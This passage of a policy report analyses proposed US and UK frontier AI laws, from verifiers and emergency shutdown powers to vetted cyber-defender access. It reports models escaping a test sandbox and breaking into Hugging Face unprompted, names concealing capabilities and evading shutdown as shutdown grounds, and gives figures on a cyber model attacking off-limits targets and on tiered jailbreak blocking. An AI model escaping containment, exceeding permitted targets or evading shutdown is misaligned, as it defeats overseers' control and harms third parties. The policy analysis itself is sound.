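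Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially, but the Under Secretary is required to review only developers' reports. A short amendment could add a fifth item to the list, covering any jailbreak above a certain level on an agreed severity scale, and would take little work.

### Audits and licensed verifiers

One of the bill's two outside checks is a yearly audit of whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The audit would catch a developer that promised to red-team its classifiers and didn't, but not one whose framework promised very little.

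Very large developers must therefore also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. To get a licence, the verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. At least every six months, it reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to respond with plans to fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on those plans.

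The government could learn of a jailbreak through the verifier even though the developer has no duty to report it. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must send a further report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. However, the verifier may not hear about the jailbreak, because the developer has to provide information only on request.

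The developer chooses and pays its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

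The July text also leaves unclear whether a developer must follow its verifier's recommendations. It requires the developer to describe the steps it has taken or intends to take, and it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. But its list of violations does not include ignoring a recommendation, so a developer could respond twice a year without changing anything.

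There may not be enough verifiers either. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that an independent private market for this work does not exist yet, so the government should do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved firms. The bill's sponsors seem to have foreseen some difficulty, because the duty starts up to a year after Commerce licenses the first verifier with room for a client. If Commerce took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the duty would start about 18 months after enactment or later. The White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, which could help create a market sooner.

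### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that breaks the reporting or verification rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that hid an incident for 30 days could therefore owe $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The federal Attorney General can sue, and so can state attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports.

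The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary might consider using this power if officials learned of a universal jailbreak that made a model write attacks on power grids.

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
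2. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. It can see the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. If the company applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April.
4. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must by then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes a fresh finding.
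5. The company can now challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, DC.

Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

This procedure is much fairer than the one Anthropic faced in June. The order must state the facts behind it and the conditions for lifting it. It can apply to particular uses, users or missing safeguards, so the Secretary would not have to take a whole model offline. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 order on the same grounds, although an administration might still use export controls and give another reason, such as Chinese access.

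The power has two weaknesses. First, a company could have to wait up to 45 days for a court to consider anything except a constitutional claim, and the hearing before then is held by the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. Second, the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that includes a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not close. An impatient Secretary could use that reading against almost any model that is good at hacking.

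### The Hugging Face breach and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two days before Obernolte introduced his bill, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped an isolated research environment during testing. They reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented" cyber incident.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on their own. This was not a jailbreak, because nobody had prompted them past their safeguards to do it. The main failure was in containment, and a classifier that detects malicious customers would have been the wrong tool to prevent it. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours as a loss of control. The bill also makes clear that reports should cover models a company uses only internally.

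Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a model stopped or slowed after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Politico reported that the possible grounds include:

- attempts by a model to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown order;
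- conduct that leads to at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- loss of control.

The bill generally covers models built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. Those companies would have to keep the technical means to cut off users, suspend risky uses and shut a model down completely. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. Officials could also choose milder steps, such as limiting access or reducing what the model can do.

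The Kill Switch Act is in some ways stronger than the FRONTIER Act against jailbreaks. Its damage threshold is a tenth as high, and published descriptions of it include no requirement that the model acted without human oversight. The government could therefore issue an order over a jailbroken model that helped criminals do $200 million of damage. But it would have to wait for the damage unless the grounds about evasion or loss of control applied. The Amazon finding about Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, since nobody had reported any harm from it.

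The duty to preserve evidence may be as useful as the shutdown power. After certain incidents, companies would have to keep forensic records, including the model's parameters and logs of its activity. Investigators could use these records to find out how an attacker got past the safeguards, which is difficult if the developer deletes customers' data after a few weeks.

The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions on AI could make American companies less competitive. Foreign governments also dislike depending on models that Washington can turn off, and Reuters reported in July that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch". Moran replies that AI should keep advancing, and that good stewardship means people must be able to control it. Mark Beall, whose AI Policy Network backs the bill, compared shutdown powers to the brakes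 that let drivers go fast.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A bipartisan Senate group was preparing another, which Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) expected as early as the following week. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), citing Reuters, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In general, a duty of care makes a company liable if it fails to take reasonable precautions. Such a duty could help victims of a jailbreak more than a list of reportable incidents would, because a court could ask whether a competent developer would have prevented the jailbreak.

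In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September and published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and FAR.AI said that a federal law on frontier AI should, at minimum, have the government set binding safety standards and require independent audits. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined six principles for legislation (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). They include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

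Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. It would also require outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves, without a licence or official standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of officials or evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

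Hashim (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he thought it better on companies' own security and on models that escape containment. After the June order, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, but a court case could be too slow to contain a universal jailbreak. An emergency order that took effect immediately, with court review within a week or two, would protect developers more than the FRONTIER Act does and give attackers less time than waiting for a court case would.

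After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

### The proposals of November and December

Trahan's revision of 19 November adds corrective orders, reports of near misses, and a system of assigned evaluators to address several gaps in the July bill.

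Corrective orders would let officials require a fix without having to claim that a catastrophe was imminent. Regulators dealing with jailbreaks would need this power most often, because most jailbreaks call for a better classifier and very few call for a shutdown. Near-miss reports could cover a universal jailbreak that a researcher found before criminals did, if the final definition is broad enough. If developers could no longer choose their own evaluators, the evaluators would have much less reason to please them.

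The SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes further. The three published an outline on 19 November and had released a discussion draft by 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs also promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to her office.

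The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would clearly cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, but less certainly a jailbreak, where the user intends the attack and the developer does not.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in early December. He had called for independent monitors inside AI companies in September, when he warned that Congress had already failed to regulate social media (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

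| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who examines models | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced on 23 July | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Obernolte has not formally joined | Independent verifiers | Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July | Not its main subject | Homeland Security Secretary |
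| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in early December | Independent verifiers | Commerce Department, which could also refuse approval |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy document from November, shares some features with the SAFE AI Act. It would sort models into official hazard levels and require safeguards for each, so a model that could break into well-defended networks would need stronger protection than one that could not. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, much as bank examiners do, and test whether the safeguards match the model's risk. They would look only at national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. The document is not a bill, and since it names no author, it's hard to tell how much support it has in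 Congress.

The main choice among these proposals is between government examiners and private ones. Government examiners stationed inside a company could test a new classifier while engineers can still change it, and they would not depend on the company for their next contract. But the government would have to recruit people who can jailbreak the best models, and AI companies can pay them much more. Private verifiers could probably grow faster, especially if officials assigned them to developers and regularly repeated some of their tests.

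Speed is a problem for all of these bills. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest weakness. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. Testing standards could take effect much sooner, since FAR.AI has already shown that a basic search for universal jailbreaks is affordable.

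### Models used only inside companies

A developer may use a new model internally for some time before releasing it. Customers cannot jailbreak the model during that time, but a dishonest employee or a thief could misuse it, and it might attack someone on its own. The signatories of the September letter therefore want independent examination before internal use as well as before release.

Obernolte and Trahan's July bill already covers much of this. A large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and the company must normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Licensed verifiers must also examine internal use, and emergency orders can restrict it. But the bill does not require anyone outside the company to test a model before its staff start using it, whereas the SAFE AI Act would.

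The FRONTIER Act's size tiers leave another gap. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on models and sold almost nothing would not count as large, because its revenue would be below $50 million. It would have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would not need a framework or an audit. Removing the revenue condition would close this gap, and the $1 billion spending condition would still exempt small companies.

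### Prospects in Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but they can reuse the existing text.

That probably favours the stronger proposals. None of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare (the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revision) would override stronger state laws. But the president can veto a bill, and Maloy is the only Republican whose name is on any of the three. Obernolte, who wrote the July bill with Trahan, is still talking to her about the new version. Beyer says the SAFE AI Act's sponsors are working with the relevant committees and want more criticism of their text before they introduce it.

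## The UK parliamentary proposals for statutory powers

UK AISI is one of the world's most experienced testers of frontier models, but no law gives it any power over developers, and it relies on their agreement to examine models. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for legislation to fill this and other gaps. Less than three weeks later, the business secretary said that testing before release should not become a legal duty.

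### Testing by consent

UK AISI grew out of commitments made at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where developers agreed to let the government test models before release. It can ask for a model, test it and publish the results, but it has no power to demand a model, order a developer to repair a safeguard or delay a release. After its testers jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, for example, no British law required OpenAI to fix anything.

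In 2024 a Commons committee raised concerns about reports that some developers had not given the institute their models as agreed, according to Computer Weekly. In a May 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief, the government told the Commons that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including Anthropic over Mythos. "Engaged" does not necessarily mean that the institute fully tested every model.

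Ministers have changed their minds about AI legislation more than once. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that in January 2025 the government agreed AI needed its own law and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Six months later an MP asked whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a jailbreak, because a hacker using the model is very unlikely to comply with a regulator.

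### The gaps the committee found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises UK AISI's work but notes that it "is not a regulator". Because developers cooperate voluntarily, they could still withhold a new model from the institute until its release, not report an incident, or do nothing when officials consider a model less safe than the developers do. The report identifies ten gaps in the British framework and makes recommendations on each.

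The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard evidence on 13 October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by UK AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The document also cites the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance and attack methods.

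Britain has no official definition of acceptable risk. The committee thinks the government should decide which risks society accepts, and answer to Parliament for it. Under the EU's code, by contrast, each developer proposes its own limit. A public limit would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, when Anthropic and the White House argued about a jailbreak without an agreed standard. But it would be difficult to write, because it would have to account for both a model's safeguards and how much hacking a jailbreak would enable.

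The committee also objects to the lack of statutory powers to access models. Such a power would matter most if a developer refused to cooperate, or stopped cooperating after an embarrassing result. It should cover the model both without safeguards and with the safeguards customers will encounter. Otherwise UK AISI may be unable to check a developer's final fixes, as happened with GPT-5.5.

Access would also help with the third gap, the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. The committee's Labour chair, Liam Byrne, raised a recent example with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. Byrne (2026) recounts in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company. There can be good reasons to keep such details from the public, but a statutory inspector could read them in confidence.

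Developers in Britain do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. At present, UK AISI has to find the problem. A duty to provide evidence would require developers to show that their safeguards work, which seems fairer, since they know their models best and profit from them. The law would need to specify a fixed test, such as a search for universal jailbreaks. The cost should be modest for companies that sell in the EU, because they already write a safety report for the AI Office and could send Britain a copy.

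Several politicians had noticed the lack of mandatory incident reporting before the committee published. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask what reporting rules applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Australia has since had a problem with late disclosure. Its prime minister complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal that its agents had breached the Medicare health system, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026). A British reporting duty would need to cover serious jailbreaks explicitly, or it would probably repeat the omission in California's law and the FRONTIER Act.

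The government also lacks the power to restrict or halt a release. If UK AISI found that anyone could easily jailbreak a new model into writing cyberattacks on power grids, ministers could only ask the developer to delay the release.

The last gap relevant to hacking is liability. A hospital attacked with the help of a jailbroken model has little chance of compensation from the developer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. The report focuses mostly on discrimination and privacy, but its principle that responsibility should sit with whoever can best prevent the harm also applies to cyberattacks, since only the developer, not the hospital, can improve a classifier.

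Byrne's committee suggests that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary. A court could not sensibly apply such a duty to every harm, because some jailbreaks will always succeed. A duty to take the precautions that competent developers already take would be more workable. The committee also suggests making it a crime to misuse models to cause harm. This would add little against hackers, because their attacks are already crimes in Britain and they often live abroad.

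### What the minister promised

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, set out the government's position in a speech on 12 October, the day before the committee's hearing. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that no country could deal with these challenges alone.

The government's firmest pledges concerned its own defences. Woollacott reports that two pilots had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, and that ministers planned to build on the pilots. Narayan thought a major cyberattack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable". The government was also considering stronger legal protections and ways to identify serious AI incidents and near misses, which might include jailbreaks.

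None of this binds developers. A ministerial speech has no legal force, and the reported pledges set no minimum strength for safeguards or deadline for reporting. Burnham's requests on 30 November were clearer but also voluntary. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

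Narayan compared the task with factory regulation in the 1830s. Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that expertise matters as much as law, and UK AISI does have over a hundred technical experts. But the factory inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills. UK AISI has no such right, so the comparison supports the committee's position at least as well as the minister's.

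### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the legislation closest to passing, covers the targets of attacks. The bill, which was in the House of Lords in October, would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and IT contractors. These organisations would have to report serious attacks to the authorities within 24 hours. This would help officials respond quickly, but an organisation under attack may not know that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one or how the attacker got past its safeguards.

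In mid-October the government proposed a new clause that would go much further. In the critical comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, for example, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers and so come under the bill.

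Most large developers probably have at least one customer of this kind, so the clause could apply to all of them. But it would address jailbreaks only indirectly. The state-backed hackers of 2025 used Claude against organisations that need not have been Anthropic's customers. A regulator acting under the clause might test only whether a model is safe for the energy company to use, and not whether an outsider could jailbreak it to attack that company. Smith also objects that ministers introduced such a broad power late in the bill's passage, with little time for debate. This complaint is reasonable, since the clause would give Britain its first real powers over frontier developers.

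The bill had not passed by 30 November, when Burnham promised to pass it and add an amendment on government services. If the October clause becomes law, it will fill part of the gap the committee identified in access to models, but it will not by itself require every developer to test models before release.

### The government's answer so far

The government has two months to respond to a committee's report, in this case until 18 January 2027. It does not appear to have sent a formal reply yet, but ministers have responded in public.

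Burnham told Byrne he wanted international agreement on four principles: human control of AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. He suggested independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's. Burnham also said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

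However, the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law. He thought legally requiring independent testing of models before release would be counter-productive. The same week, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

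These statements are hard to combine into one policy. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had already reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Whether a duty would cost Britain its access

Reynolds's main worry is that Britain could pass a law and then lose "access to the frontier models". Officials also fear that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Developers give the institute versions of their models that have no safeguards and help its staff test them. If a bad result could lead to a ban, their lawyers might tell them to provide only what the law requires.

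Parliament could reduce this risk by giving the legal powers to a separate regulator and leaving UK AISI as a research body. Britain does something similar in aviation, where one organisation investigates accidents and another regulates airlines. The regulator would need some way to learn of serious findings, so the separation could not be complete. The law could also let the regulator demand access only after a developer had refused a reasonable request, so companies that already cooperate would notice little change.

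Smith blames regulation for keeping AI models out of Britain and the EU. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. If the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, similar rules in Britain would lead developers to delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred. The true effect could be smaller, because the EU has other strict technology laws and a week's delay counts the same as a model that is never released.

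Even a short delay can harm cyber defence, since attackers abroad could use a new model while British defenders waited for it. Any test before release should therefore be quick, but the risk of delay is a weak reason to have no statutory powers at all.

Developers' consent is also less secure than Reynolds's argument suggests. They can withdraw it after a change of leadership or a quarrel over results. The American government can also cut off access, as it did in June when its order took Fable 5 away from British users. Britain had passed no law to provoke the order, and its good relations with developers did not prevent it. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reported a parliamentary committee's warning that foreign powers could cut Britain off from key technologies.

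### How far Britain can reach foreign developers

Byrne's committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. But Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already does this with foreign companies, although it has about 450 million people to Britain's 70 million, so a developer would lose much more by leaving the EU market than the British one. Britain also has some leverage over the companies because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

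What Britain could achieve depends on which power it used.

| Power | How Britain could enforce it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| See models, test results and incident reports | Fines, or a ban on British sales | Little hold over a developer with no business in Britain |
| Require stronger safeguards | Fines, or a ban on British sales | The developer could strengthen them for British customers only |
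| Halt a release | A ban on British sales | Attackers abroad keep the model while British defenders lose it |
| Make developers compensate victims | British courts | Victims may have to collect the money abroad |

The power to halt a release would do the least against hackers, although it sounds the strongest. Someone who wants to attack a British hospital can open an account in another country, where a ban on British sales would not apply. The power could still be useful as a threat, or if the United States and the EU acted at the same time.

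Powers to obtain information would work better. If developers had to report serious jailbreaks to the UK within three days, the NCSC could warn hospitals and banks wherever the attacker was. Complying would cost a large developer very little, so few would leave the British market over it. These powers would not reach a Chinese company that publishes its models for free and sells nothing in Britain. The committee treats irreversible releases as a separate gap.

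An international agreement would give Britain more reach, especially if the United States and China joined. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, so each country would still need its own law to make developers comply. Waiting for the Manchester Compact before drafting British powers over access and incident reporting would therefore delay legislation that Britain will need anyway.

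## Vetted access for defenders as an alternative to blocking

A law that made developers block hacking requests would also deny help to many people who test and repair computer systems, because they often need the same help as intruders. Developers have begun to check who their security customers are and to switch off some safeguards for those they approve. A legislature could build on these programmes instead of making developers block everyone.

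### What blocking costs defenders

The public versions of Claude "have conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits and getting around logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards on. For approved defenders, OpenAI removed the outer filters, but the figure rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose requests that a cautious model is likely to refuse,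 so the results are weak evidence about everyday work such as reviewing code. The test also did not measure how much time defenders lose to refusals.

Security professionals' own accounts are mixed. Users interviewed for CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* complained that guardrails hindered defensive work but did not meaningfully prevent it. One of them, Eran Kinsbruner of the security firm Checkmarx, objected that he could scan files on his own machine but not code stored on sites like GitHub. The cost seems higher for people who simulate attacks. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, another security company, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. (OpenAI published his comment to promote the model, and greater skill may explain part of the improvement.)

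Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, doubts that restrictions are worth the burden they put on law-abiding defenders. He told CyberScoop that rival models are only months behind, so the limits cause adversaries a "small hiccup". Vetted access is meant to let defenders use the best models during those months, and if it does, his objection is weaker.

### The four categories of cyber request

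In July 2026 Anthropic published examples of the four categories that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 use.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, taking stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to check its defences), writing exploits, testing industrial control systems | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
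| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits the first group of techniques because it helps attackers far more than defenders. The distinction is imperfect, since defenders regularly practise some of these techniques, such as hiding from security software.

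In the high-risk category, the company's test is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to break into its network before criminals do. The firm's tester guesses a weak password, gains administrator rights and moves to the server that holds patient records. A criminal would take the same steps, but the tester has a contract and writes a report at the end.

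A classifier cannot verify that a user has a contract for security work, and the hackers in the 2025 Claude campaign posed as a security firm. Evidence of authorization has to come from outside the conversation, so developers have started vetting their customers.

### How the vetted programmes work

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations that secure critical software. By the summer, Anthropic was expanding it to roughly 200, all of which had to meet its security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). In October, Anthropic merged it with a separate programme for security teams and created three tiers. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers and is now part of Daybreak, the company's line of security products.

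| Tier | Who can qualify | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing as well, but not ransomware or physical damage |
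| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or transfers between banks | The most, with the fewest blocks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the outer filters, for defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations that do advanced testing | Models trained to write exploits and simulate attacks |

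Todd describes Anthropic's access tiers in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The company aims to answer Defense Access applications within a few days, but Red Team Access reviews take a few weeks. It reviews Specialized Access applicants together with the US government. Every enrolled organisation must let Anthropic keep its data so the company can look for misuse, although Anthropic planned to offer an option without data retention in the autumn.

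OpenAI verifies its customers' identities, restricts what they may do, monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements. Since 1 September, individual customers have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that protects an account even if someone steals the password.

Anthropic tested its tiers on 50 attempted multi-stage attacks. Its public model blocked every attempt at the first prompt, and Defense Access blocked 46. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as without safeguards. Preventing misuse of Red Team Access therefore depends almost entirely on the approval process.

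### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released a model for this market. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". At first only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Each could let a person with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

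OpenAI also tested whether the model stays within its permitted targets, a concern since its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The test gives the model a difficult task in an environment that also contains services that are easy to break into but off limits. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), GPT-6 Cyber attacked these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in none once OpenAI added safety instructions. This large improvement protects against a model that exceeds an honest user's instructions, but a dishonest user could tell the model that a hospital's network is a permitted target.

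Riley also reports that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, except on long, multi-step tasks. If so, vetted customers benefit more from fewer refusals than from greater skill. A criminal who fully jailbroke Astra would then get much of what OpenAI reserves for vetted customers. Vetted access can make strict safeguards less of a burden on defenders, but it only works if the safeguards on the public model are strong.

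The benefits also depend on whether anyone fixes the flaws the models find. Anthropic says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, a figure based on a survey of some partners. Todd cites an analysis of Anthropic's public disclosure record by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the record, with only 202 of them marked as fixed. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since the record covers a small part of the findings, but flaws are clearly being fixed more slowly than they are found.

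### OpenAI's blueprint

On 21 October OpenAI asked governments to set binding security requirements. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes requiring four groups to secure the systems they control. The examples below illustrate what that could involve.

- **Developers** train the models. They could have to isolate their tests properly and protect the models' parameters from theft.
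- **Inference providers** host and run models, including models that other companies built. They could have to protect their servers and watch for stolen accounts.
- **Deployers** offer models, or applications based on them, to end users. They could have to limit which tools an agent can reach.
- **Users** could have to protect their own accounts and restrict what they let an agent do.

Spreading the duties this way makes sense because the developer often cannot see everything. If another company hosts the model, that company has the records an investigator would need. But securing a company's own systems does not stop its customers from attacking other people's. A jailbroken model running on a secure server can still help someone break into a hospital's systems, so a law based on the blueprint would need a separate duty to make safeguards resist jailbreaks.

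OpenAI has a commercial interest in the plan because it sells the kind of advanced AI it wants governments to put "into defenders' hands". Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of the year, and the company is offering defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits. It also has reason to favour duties that other companies share, since its own models carried out the Hugging Face breach. None of this makes the proposals wrong, but a government that paid for defenders' access should let them choose among suppliers.

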